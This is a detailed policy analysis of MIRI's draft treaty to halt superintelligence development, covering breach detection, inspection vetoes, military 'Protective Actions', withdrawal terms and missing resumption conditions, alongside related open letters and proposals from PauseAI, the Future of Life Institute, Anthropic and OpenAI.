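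In August 2025 the drafters assumed that existing models could not substantially advance work on superintelligence. That assumption may not hold by the time governments reach an agreement. In June 2026 Scher wrote that the leading AI companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, although people still played an important part. He expected AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect.

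It is less clear how much this would speed up progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Scher notes that earlier studies disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow automated research. If it would slow research a lot, a secret team with few chips would gain little from AI assistants, because they would produce ideas faster than the team could test them.

The draft lets people keep running existing models, so each delay would leave them with more capable AI research assistants. *The Closing Window* concludes that restrictions aimed at people would be far less effective once AI could automate the work of human researchers. A secret project would then need chips but no human experts for officials to interview.

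Scher considers several remedies. Software could scan what users ask a model and what it answers, but people might disguise their research, and the scan would have to cover nearly every relevant chip because inference needs so few chips. Governments could also let chips run only approved models, but this resembles the copy protection used for films and music, which has a poor record. Another option is to stop developers from building models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 percent of the training data. Testers would then have to show that a model lacked an ability, which they cannot yet do reliably.

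None of these measures would reach someone who ran a downloaded model on fifteen H100s and used some of the chips for small experiments, because the agreement would leave that hardware unmonitored. Still, as Scher also notes, monitoring AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### Scientific freedom

Restricting human researchers raises serious legal objections, at least in the United States. The drafters cite American law on nuclear weapons, which treats design information as secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would probably be challenged on the same grounds.

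The drafters' example of voluntary restraint, the 1975 Asilomar conference, is more encouraging. Biologists there agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But Article VIII would go further and end the main work of many AI researchers.

Scher and colleagues respond to critics who fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the alternative is worse, because without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They would reduce the risk of abuse by keeping official powers narrow, sharing control among several countries and making decisions transparent. This is a good argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does little to address the risk to individual researchers. Under Article IX, Chinese officials could interview a Chinese dissident who works on AI in Canada. A Canadian observer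 might prevent threats during the interview, but not later pressure on relatives in China. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

The ban could also prolong the halt. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems, yet Article VIII has no exemption for alignment research like the one for medicine. Methods for controlling a model often also make it more capable. Training on human feedback, for instance, made chatbots both better behaved and more useful. If the division banned the next such method, researchers would lose a tool they might need to meet the conditions for resumption. Classifying alignment research as Controlled would let it continue under supervision.

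## MIRI's draft agreement: finding a breach, responding to it, and leaving

The training limits and research bans in MIRI's draft restrain a government only if others can detect a breach and respond to it. Articles X and XI set out how the parties investigate and judge a suspected breach. Article XII lets a single party act without waiting for that judgement, by military force if necessary. The last three articles cover tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal. None of the fifteen articles sets a condition for ending the halt.

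### Where the evidence comes from

Scher and colleagues expect the parties' own intelligence agencies to supply much of the evidence. They decided against giving the Technical Body its own intelligence service. That would be unprecedented, and they think it is unnecessary because every state already has a strong reason to watch for superintelligence projects. Under the draft, parties may not interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, or deliberately hide things from these systems. The draft also has the United States and China each run a separate verification programme.

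Insiders are the other main source of information, especially about military sites that satellites cannot see into. Article X voids confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting, requires parties to offer them and their families asylum, and treats retaliation as a violation in itself. It also protects people who report to a foreign government, which the 2023 treaty does not.

Two of its clauses conflict, though. The Technical Body must protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but it must also give the United States and China "all information it receives", unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer told the Technical Body about a secret military cluster, the Chinese government could demand to see the report. Removing the engineer's name might not help if only a dozen people knew about the cluster. The engineer would be safer going to an American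 embassy, which Article X also allows. Negotiators should exempt whistleblowers' reports from the duty to share everything.

### From complaint to inspection

If American satellites detected unexplained heat from a factory in western China, the United States would notify China under Article XI and share its concern with the Director-General and the Executive Council. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain the heat. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled this procedure, allows ten days. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask the Council to help settle the matter, and could request a challenge inspection.

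| Step | Deadline | How it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| China acknowledges the notice | 36 hours | China ignores it |
| China explains | 5 days | China gives an evasive answer |
| The Council approves an inspection | None | Either member refuses |
| Both countries approve the inspectors | None | China rejects the names |
| Inspectors enter the site | 24 hours after the Council's call | China keeps them out, in open breach |
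| The Council finds a violation | None | Probably, either member refuses |

The United States could skip the first two steps, because Article X lets any party request an inspection as soon as it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. This would preserve some surprise against most countries, but not against China, which sits on the Council and would learn of the request immediately. Officials from other parties may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, but only once the Council has called for the inspection. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers, which a few lorries could take away while the Council was still discussing the request.

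The drafters chose short deadlines in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. The five days for an explanation and the 24 hours for access add up to six days. In that time, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would complete about half of a $10^{24}$ FLOP run, while a cluster of 10,000 could complete five runs. Six days is therefore tolerable for the smaller cluster, which is more likely to have escaped notice. But the Council has no deadline between these two steps.

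The draft also allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year in one party's territory. That is probably enough for most countries. But by the drafters' estimate, China has enough smuggled chips to fill at least 100 clusters of 1,000 chips each, and inspectors would need five years to visit 100 suspected sites there. The Council can raise the limit, again by consensus.

### A veto for the accused

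A challenge inspection needs the agreement of both Council members, so the United States and China can each block an inspection at home or in a friendly country. The procedure therefore works best against countries that neither superpower wants to protect. If China suspected a British laboratory, for example, the United States could block the inspection, but Britain could not.

Even after an inspection is approved, the accuser and the accused must both accept the inspection team. The Technical Body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent a long argument over names. However, the draft does not specify whether a government that has accepted a list may still reject individuals on it after an accusation. Requiring governments to object before any accusation would close this loophole.

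Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. No state is known to have requested one, which suggests that a strong legal right is not enough. Governments may fear the diplomatic damage from making an accusation, or from an inspection that finds nothing. Still, the possibility of an inspection that the accused can't prevent should deter some cheating, and MIRI's draft lacks that deterrent for the two countries where it matters most.

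The book treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is closer to the chemical weapons model. A majority of its fifteen-member council can approve an inspection even if both superpowers object, although the inspected state must still approve the team.

A serious argument for the veto is that the superpowers might not join without it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of atomic energy and denied violators the protection of a Security Council veto. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the United States and its friends to outvote it. MIRI's draft gives each superpower a veto and relies on independent intelligence to compensate. The United States could therefore become convinced, without any inspection, that China was cheating, but it would have little evidence to show anyone else.

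### Whether a finding needs consensus

If the Council determines that a party has violated the agreement, it can demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures such as sabotage and military strikes. The draft does not make clear how the Council determines that a violation has occurred.

Article III requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions" but does not define "proactive", so China might be able to veto a finding that it violated the agreement. Such a finding could count as proactive because it leads to penalties that would not otherwise apply, or as reactive because it responds to a complaint. Article III also says that without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted". This suggests the second reading, since the phrase fits a new budget or policy better than a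 verdict about the past.

The second reading does not help an accuser much, because the draft has no other rule for findings that fall outside the consensus rule. The United States might announce a violation on its own authority and China might announce that there had been none, and the text would support both equally. The book treaty avoided this by requiring a simple majority for every decision without a special rule. The drafters dropped that provision when they replaced the fifteen-member council.

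MIRI probably intends the Council to decide by consensus. Its 2026 summary says that the Council performs its governance functions by "unanimous consensus" and that it may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". The Council could be neutral in a dispute between Brazil and India, but not in a dispute between its own two members, because the accuser and the accused would then be the arbitrators.

Excluding the accused from the vote would not solve this, because the accuser would then decide alone. Adding members would make things worse if each of them also got a veto. The two changes might work together, because with five members and the accused excluded, four governments would have to agree on a violation, and a superpower could not veto a finding against itself. Negotiators could instead send disputes to a panel of arbitrators whom both countries had chosen in advance. The chemical weapons treaty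 encourages states to take such cases to the International Court of Justice by agreement, but MIRI's Article XI omits that provision.

### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII allows any party to take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing ASI in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. These can include sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing chips, disabling a facility or destroying hardware in a military strike. The target may be a party or a country that never joined. A party can act without an inspection and without a finding or recommendation from the Council.

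The draft does not define "credible". Under the presumption in Article II, credible evidence of a secret run above the training limits would also count as credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the resulting model was mediocre. An undeclared cluster not known to have trained anything would be a harder case. The presumption doesn't cover chips, so the accuser would have to show how the owner intended to use them.

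Several safeguards apply:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort. Except in emergencies, other measures come first, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- It may not serve as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims.
- The acting state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
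- It must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security allows, that identifies the targets and the conditions for stopping.
- The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and may penalise an improper one.

The public statement is probably the most useful of these. A government that had to name the facility and explain what would make it stop would find it harder to turn a narrow strike into a larger war. The review is much weaker. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it could presumably veto any finding that the strike was disproportionate, while a smaller country that did the same could not.

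It is also unclear who decides that an action should end. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, if somebody verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed its hardware, or if the attacker decides that the threat is over. In a conflict between the superpowers, the attacker could block certification if that requires the Council's agreement. It could also dispute the verification. For example, if China destroyed every chip in a targeted building, it might still have to persuade the United States that it had no others.

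Under Article XII, parties also promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions or treat them as provocations. A government whose data centre had just been blown up would almost certainly call the attack unmeasured, so the promise would lapse when it was needed. Countries outside the agreement would not have made the promise.

Under the draft, a single government can launch a missile strike based only on its own reading of its intelligence, but additional monitoring, one of the mildest penalties, probably needs the accused party's consent. This is the draft's most dangerous feature, because a deadlocked Council would push an accuser towards a strike.

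### The drafters' defence and the objections to it

Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. If the text left out force, states could still use it, but without the draft's duties to limit harm and explain the action. They also believe that deterrence works better when everybody knows what will happen to a secret project. MIRI adds that the draft is meant to avert war by giving states alternatives, including verification, a way to settle disputes and an orderly exit.

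Requiring a finding of breach before states can respond would also let a cheating superpower veto everyone else's self-defence. The UN Charter lets a state under attack defend itself without waiting for the Security Council, and requires it to report its actions immediately.

But the Charter's rule applies "if an armed attack occurs", and other countries can usually see whether one has. A training run in a closed building looks much like any other work in a data centre, and many international lawyers would deny that it counts as an armed attack. The Charter prevails over other treaties when they conflict, so Article XII could not legalise a strike that the Charter forbids. In their notes to the book treaty, which has nearly the same article, the drafters acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law".

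The precedents the drafters cite also offer limited reassurance. They are the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases an international inspection body had already reported that the target was not complying, a step Article XII omits. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China do.

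MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends the wider approach by comparing the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals. Britain fought beside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The essay argues that deterrence is not enough because some powerful actors believe so strongly in winning the race that threats won't stop them. It concludes that countries that want to survive must make it impossible for anyone to build ASI unsafely.

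The comparison with wartime alliances explains why rivals might join and how much they might spend, but it fits less well once one member suspects the other. Britain and the Soviet Union faced an enemy that both could see, while under this agreement the threat might be an ally's laboratory. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is not external in the way a hostile state is. Even a shared external enemy did not stop Chinese Nationalist troops from attacking an allied Communist army in January 1941, more than four years before Japan's defeat.

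A commenter on MIRI's essay thought it "very risky" for the United States and China to fight each other to stop AGI, and hoped they would instead cooperate to keep AGI from countries further behind, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. That plan is more realistic, but the two leading developers would not restrain each other.

In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes an escalating response that starts with sanctions, moves to cyber operations and ends with seizing or disabling hardware. The coalition would also offer these countries access to its supervised chips if they joined. The early steps might well be enough against a small state that depends on imported chips. China makes some of its own chips and could withstand sanctions for longer, so an accuser would get to seizing or disabling hardware sooner.

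On LessWrong, eva b proposed that middle powers form a coalition to prevent any country, including a superpower, from developing ASI. eva b accepts Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft as a possible verification system, but adds measures such as trade restrictions to get other countries to join. This would give countries without a seat on MIRI's Council some influence over the two that have one, though their trade might matter less to a superpower that thought it was about to win the race to ASI.

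A modest change would keep the right to act while making it harder to misuse. Except in a real emergency, a state could be required to request an inspection and wait a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours, before using force. During the wait, the Technical Body would publish a short, non-binding account of the evidence that neither superpower could veto. Other governments could then judge whether the evidence supported the accusation, and a refusal to admit inspectors would itself count as evidence.

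### The missing condition for resumption

The agreement has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues wrote at its launch that the halt might have to last for decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that building the agreement to last lets governments choose a shorter halt later.

Their report, as distinct from the articles, states that the agreement should persist until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous". The conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include" four things:

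1. A strong field of alignment research that has successfully solved problems for years.
2. An established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work.
3. Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
4. A globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might also require solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. These are sensible subjects for a negotiation, but no government could invoke them as written. They are examples in a commentary, with no way to measure whether the problems have been solved and no one assigned to judge.

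The first condition has a deeper problem, because the drafters expect that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a ten-year record of success with models below the training limit would be weak evidence about superintelligence, though it would be stronger if researchers had predicted which methods would fail.

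Consensus is equally hard to define. The report cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences said that if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, the chance of an extremely bad outcome would be at least 10 percent. It doesn't specify how far that share would have to fall, or whose opinions would count. The halt would also change the survey results, since many of the people surveyed would have left the field.

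The fourth condition is partly circular, like the finding expected from the 2023 treaty's agency. A monitored project would presumably have to train models above $10^{24}$ FLOP to be of much use, so it would first need an exemption from the limit it was meant to help lift.

The Technical Body's tests of new models might supply some of the evidence. Under Article XIII, the detailed results stay confidential unless the Director-General thinks that releasing them may reduce the risk of extinction. Most countries would therefore have to trust a summary. The tests also cover only permitted models, so they could more easily show that the limit was too high than that it was too low.

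Scher and colleagues also foresee a much worse reason to resume. If leaders believed that a secret project might succeed despite the agreement, they might weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves. Their decision would then depend on how far ahead they thought the rival was, regardless of whether anyone had solved alignment.

### The legal routes out of the halt

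| Route | Who must agree | What it can lift |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the training limits | The Technical Body, if neither Council member vetoes it | The limits on the size of runs |
| An exemption | The Technical Body, if neither Council member vetoes it | The limits for a particular activity |
| An amendment | The United States and China | Anything, including the ban on ASI |
| Withdrawal | Nobody | The departing state's own obligations |

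The Technical Body could raise the main limit in steps, say from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, and stop if it found something alarming in its tests. This would be the most cautious way to resume. But the research bans would remain in force, and Article I would still forbid ASI "by any means".

The Director-General's thirty-day emergency power could also be used to raise the training limits, because the text does not restrict it to lowering them. If a country outside the agreement seemed close to ASI, the Director-General could conceivably let members train larger models to defend themselves. In thirty days, 100,000 H100s could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 260 times the normal limit. Council members can generally veto the Technical Body's decisions, but the emergency clause mentions their veto only for what happens after the thirty days. Adding one word to allow only stricter limits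 would prevent this use of the power.

Exemptions suit a small number of supervised experiments. The draft names safety evaluations as an example of a safe activity, but a run meant to test whether a larger model was safe might not qualify as one. An exemption also cannot authorise ASI.

Only an amendment can end the halt, and an amendment requires the support of just two parties, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure, and write that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties". But if the American and Chinese presidents both wanted ASI, their governments could quickly end the halt for the whole world without testing anything. They could also legalise a joint project and keep the ban for everybody else.

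The book treaty errs in the opposite direction, because any party can block an amendment to its main text. One small state could therefore prolong the ban forever, or sell its consent. A better rule might require agreement from the United States and China, a two-thirds vote of the other parties, and a published safety assessment. Each requirement would guard against a different failure, but together they would make a mistaken halt slow to correct.

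Governments could negotiate the conditions for resumption at the start, when neither side knows which of them will want to restart first. MIRI's own example of Bretton Woods, where the Allies planned the postwar financial system while they were still fighting, supports settling the conditions early. MIRI also calls its plan forward-looking because it aims to solve the problems of ASI "so that the halt can be concluded".

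### Leaving without the chips

A state may withdraw on the same grounds as under the 2023 treaty. It must give twelve months' notice, compared with six months under the 2023 treaty and 90 days under the chemical weapons treaty. During that year, it must help the other states ensure that it cannot develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send every covered chip cluster, and assets such as chipmaking machines, out of its territory to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them.

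These terms close the gap that the 2023 treaty leaves during the notice period. The drafters found little precedent for them. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, to show why ordinary withdrawal terms are too weak.

A leading AI power would lose a great deal by leaving. The computing capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI alone would be worth roughly $53 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. The United States would have to export or destroy that capacity and much more. It would also lose the use of existing large models, which the remaining members could keep running.

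A government that wanted to race would be more likely to stay in the agreement and cheat, or to openly stop complying and risk a response, than to give a year's notice and hand over its hardware. The withdrawal terms could also harm an honest party. If the United States had good evidence that China was cheating but the Council was deadlocked, the United States would have to give up its chips to leave lawfully, while China kept its own. Unlike the 2023 treaty, MIRI's draft makes leaving a poor response to a suspected breach, which gives the accuser another reason to consider a strike. The terms would be fairer with an exception for a state whose complaint an independent panel had upheld.

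Article XV works badly if one of the two founding members leaves. During the notice year, that member would still sit on the Council and could veto any proposed destination for its chips, leaving destruction as the only option. After it left, the other founder would be the only Council member, unless the Council had expanded, and could amend the agreement alone. The agreement would probably collapse. The drafters note that American withdrawal ended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in much the same way, and that Russia announced six years later that it would no longer comply.

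A state that leaves the agreement can still face Protective Actions if it pursues ASI. The draft describes how a state can avoid these actions by cooperating with the removal of chips, so a government that kept its data centres could expect others to treat that as evidence that it planned to pursue ASI. MIRI acknowledges that the threat may fail, since states that have their own hardware and doubt that anyone can stop a rival's project may abandon the agreement and join the race to build ASI.

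When a forum reader doubted that governments would permanently hand over power, a member of the MIRI team admitted having little confidence in the specific terms, but argued that joining would still be the better choice because countries outside the agreement would struggle to get chips. This argument is persuasive for a country that imports its chips, but much less so for the United States and China, which would bring most of the hardware into the agreement.

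Scher and colleagues list stronger mechanisms left out of the draft. The two superpowers could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently disable the chips, or they could require continuing permission from several governments for the chips to run, which Aguirre also mentions. They could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the hardware if its owner withdrew. Any of these would make the surrender of chips enforceable without bombing. But a false alarm or a hacker could trigger a permanent switch and destroy billions of dollars of equipment, so continuing permission seems safer, provided no single government can withhold it.

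## Open letters and political demands that name conditions for ending a halt

The fifteen articles of MIRI's draft treaty contain no condition for ending the halt, but some much shorter open letters and political demands do. Signing them created no legal duties, so their wording did not have to be as exact as a treaty's. A government that wanted to act on one of these conditions would have to decide what it meant.

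Three of these texts are calls for an outright halt. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter to AI companies. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed several versions of a treaty, and PauseAI (2025) gives specific limits. The institute reprinted the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

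| Text | Start | What must stop | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's letter | Immediately | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | After "at least 6 months" |
| PauseAI (2025) | Immediately in individual countries, then worldwide by treaty | Training of general AI above any of three limits | When people know how to build it safely and keep it under democratic control |
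| Future of Life Institute's statement | No date | "Development of superintelligence" | Not before scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" |

### Six months in 2023

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but offered no way to compare a planned system with that model. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so competitors could not use that figure as a limit, and they could compare abilities only after training. Each company would have decided for itself whether its next model was more powerful.

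The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, during which AI companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the protocols were not ready after six months, a company could have resumed training on the grounds that the stated period had passed. Its critics could have pointed to another passage in the letter, in which the signatories oppose building powerful systems until people can be confident of good results and manageable dangers.

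The safety standard is also uncertain. In a footnote, the letter supports "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a lower standard, since a patient, for example, can reasonably choose an operation without being sure beyond reasonable doubt that it is safe.

The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include "all key actors", but did not list the actors. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. The letter also set no common start date, so a company that stopped in April could have resumed in October, while a rival that stopped in June would have had to wait until December. If companies failed to act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but did not specify its length.

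### PauseAI's limits and the coalition veto

In PauseAI (2024), the group still used GPT-4's capabilities as one of its limits. Four months later it replaced the comparison with an exam score. Under the newer version, a general-purpose model needs a guarantee of safety before training if it meets any one of these tests:

- It has more than $10^{12}$ parameters.
- Its training takes more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.
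- Its developers expect it to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters and about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training, falls below the first two limits. But DeepSeek reported a score of 90.8 percent on the MMLU exam, so a developer who expected that result would have needed the guarantee. A dishonest developer could avoid this by predicting 85 percent and calling the actual score a surprise. The exam is also a poor measure of danger because it tests knowledge, not dangerous skills.

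PauseAI's proposal would require an international agency's approval for training runs above a low size threshold, for example a billion parameters. Models that small can run on a phone. The proposal lists nine ways to detect forbidden runs, including chip tracking and rewards for whistleblowers, but no penalty for a government that allows such a run.

The group accepts that nobody may ever learn to align AI and says the ban should then be permanent. But it doesn't explain what would count as a guarantee or how the agency's members would vote on one.

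By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had added a political condition. "A sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for instance because they disliked its instructions or values. This reasonably addresses the fear that one country would use a perfectly controllable superintelligence to dominate the rest, but "sufficiently large" could mean very different things. If every state had one vote, 97 of the UN's 193 members would form a majority, although the 97 least populous have less than a tenth of the world's people. India and China could block deployment by themselves if votes followed population and a third were enough.

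### Which scientists, and how many?

The 2025 statement requires "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". MIRI's list of possible conditions includes a similar consensus. Because of the word "will", the statement's condition would not be met if scientists agreed that a safe method exists but expected some companies to ignore it. The words "not lifted before" also mean that governments could keep the ban even after both of the statement's conditions were met.

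Suppose an institute asks 5,000 AI researchers whether developers will build superintelligence safely. If 1,500 reply and 80 percent of them say yes, a government that wants to resume will cite the 80 percent. An opponent will point out that only 1,200 people, or 24 percent of those asked, said yes. They could also disagree about whom to ask. Researchers at AI companies know the systems well, but many would profit from lifting the ban. A panel of only safety specialists would have less commercial interest in the answer, though critics might say people choose that field because they are already worried.

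The question would need to include a number, because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent might call the project safe compared with other dangers, or very unsafe given what is at stake.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines expert consensus as a treaty condition. Governments could appoint a council to estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke writes that governments should end the agreement if the chance is substantially lower with it, which must be a slip, since that is when the agreement does the most good. It would make more sense to end it when keeping it no longer reduces the risk by much. Even then, governments might reject the council's estimate because they were more or less cautious than its members, or cared more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

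The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems chosen in advance. An experiment that Finke describes shows how carefully negotiators would have to word those problems. Developers paid testers to make a protected AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. After a combined 3,000 hours, many testers had succeeded in some cases, but none in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. The system would have met a treaty's requirement to survive "expert testing" in the first trial but not in the second.

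### Whose public?

The other condition, "strong public buy-in", doesn't specify which country's public must agree, what share of it, or how to measure agreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports a poll by the organisers in which 64 percent of American adults agreed with the statement's position and 5 percent supported the status quo. If 64 percent is strong support for imposing a ban, the same share would presumably be strong support for lifting it, even with more than a third of the country opposed or undecided.

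A worldwide measure raises a different problem. India and China have about 35 percent of the world's people. If 75 percent of them wanted to resume and only 40 percent of everyone else did, the global figure would be

$$0.35 \times 75\% + 0.65 \times 40\% \approx 52\%.$$

A majority of people would favour superintelligence while majorities in most countries might oppose it. Opinion would also be hard to measure, because people in China may not feel free to contradict their government in a poll. Finke notes that most countries have little data on public attitudes to limiting AI.

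Support could also change after the ban ended. If 70 percent of the public approved in March and a serious accident cut that to 30 percent in May, the statement would not bring the ban back. A treaty could require evidence of lasting support, such as two votes a year apart, although each vote would give companies and campaigners another chance to influence the result.

### Why leave the conditions open?

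According to a note published with it, the statement is meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A precise condition would have made that harder. People who would accept agreement among 60 percent of scientists and people who would insist on 95 percent can both sign the existing sentence, but they could not both sign one that specified a percentage. The same is true of people who fear extinction and people who mainly fear unemployment. The institute's website lists 134,015 signatories, compared with 31,810 for the longer and more specific letter of 2023, though brevity is only one possible reason for the difference.

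The organisers also didn't need to write the law themselves, because legislators can take a widely supported principle and hold hearings on the details, as they do with most public demands. The open wording becomes a problem only when somebody treats the signatures as support for a particular rule. The signatures show that many people want a ban now, but not that they would accept MIRI's compute cap or agree on when to lift it.

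The statement doesn't define "development" or give percentages, and the missing definition would matter sooner. The accompanying note defines superintelligence in the usual way, but a company training its next model could say it expects the model to fall short of that. Governments would need a compute cap or some other limit to know which projects to stop on the first day of a halt.

### Slower progress instead of a halt

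Many demands made in 2026 are for slower progress. "Pacing" appears in the titles of a July open letter by AI company employees and two essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The idea had already appeared in the 2023 letter, which approvingly quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", although the signatories asked for a full stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

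A halt keeps AI below some level until somebody decides otherwise, while a slower pace lets developers reach that level later without anyone having to declare it safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, contains examples of both. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants American law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. If each generation would otherwise take 180 days and depended on help from the last, the wait would lengthen the cycle to between 240 and 270 days and cut the pace by a quarter to a third. The real effect would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

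The waiting period ends on a set date, so it needs no resumption clause. Amodei also proposes letting authorities block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. That rule does need a resumption clause, and the law would have to define what counts as a matching improvement. If the safeguards never caught up, the block would become a halt for the companies it covered, much like the one in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Yet Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

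Amodei's plan would also give China no say. He wants to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies can use their lead to develop AI more carefully. The treaty drafts, by contrast, depend on China agreeing to restrain its own companies.

Miotti objects that slower progress leaves the danger of extinction in place, which is persuasive if the extra months produce no better safety methods. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI, so more time for careful work could reduce it. Anthropic has started with smaller steps than Amodei wants the law to require. It plans to test a 14-day wait. It also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will judge for itself whether that was long enough.

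American legislators disagree about whether slowing down is enough. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Representative Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams reports that his proposal would permanently outlaw superintelligence. The pause in his bill with Sanders would last only until a federal review process existed, so Congress could end it by setting up a review office, even if that office had not yet found any model safe. The bill would not stop Chinese companies, which may be why Sanders also called in September for a treaty between Presidents Trump and Xi.

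### OpenAI's adjustable limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for continuing to build smarter AI within those limits. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people can monitor what a model is doing.

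OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity along with other evaluations. It gave no numbers, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might play. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Until that changes, rivals would have to trust a company's claim that it was below a threshold.

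Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and "as human capabilities grow". He didn't specify whose confidence. The second condition may be circular, because a programmer can do far more with a good AI assistant than without one. If regulators counted that as growth in human capabilities, each better model would raise the limit for the next. The limit would hardly move in a decade if they counted only what people can do unaided. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and accepted that the details would matter a lot.

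News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged developers a week earlier to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold. This approach would suit a treaty because rivals would know the test before either had a finished model to defend. An earlier OpenAI proposal, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, also called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", but the organisation would still need a rule for deciding when to do so.

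### A proposed exit clause

Nobody appears to have published another agreement written as treaty articles since MIRI did in November 2025. The closest thing to a new clause on resumption is the recommendation in Finke's workshop paper, which assumes a compute cap like MIRI's and an agreement between China and NATO members.

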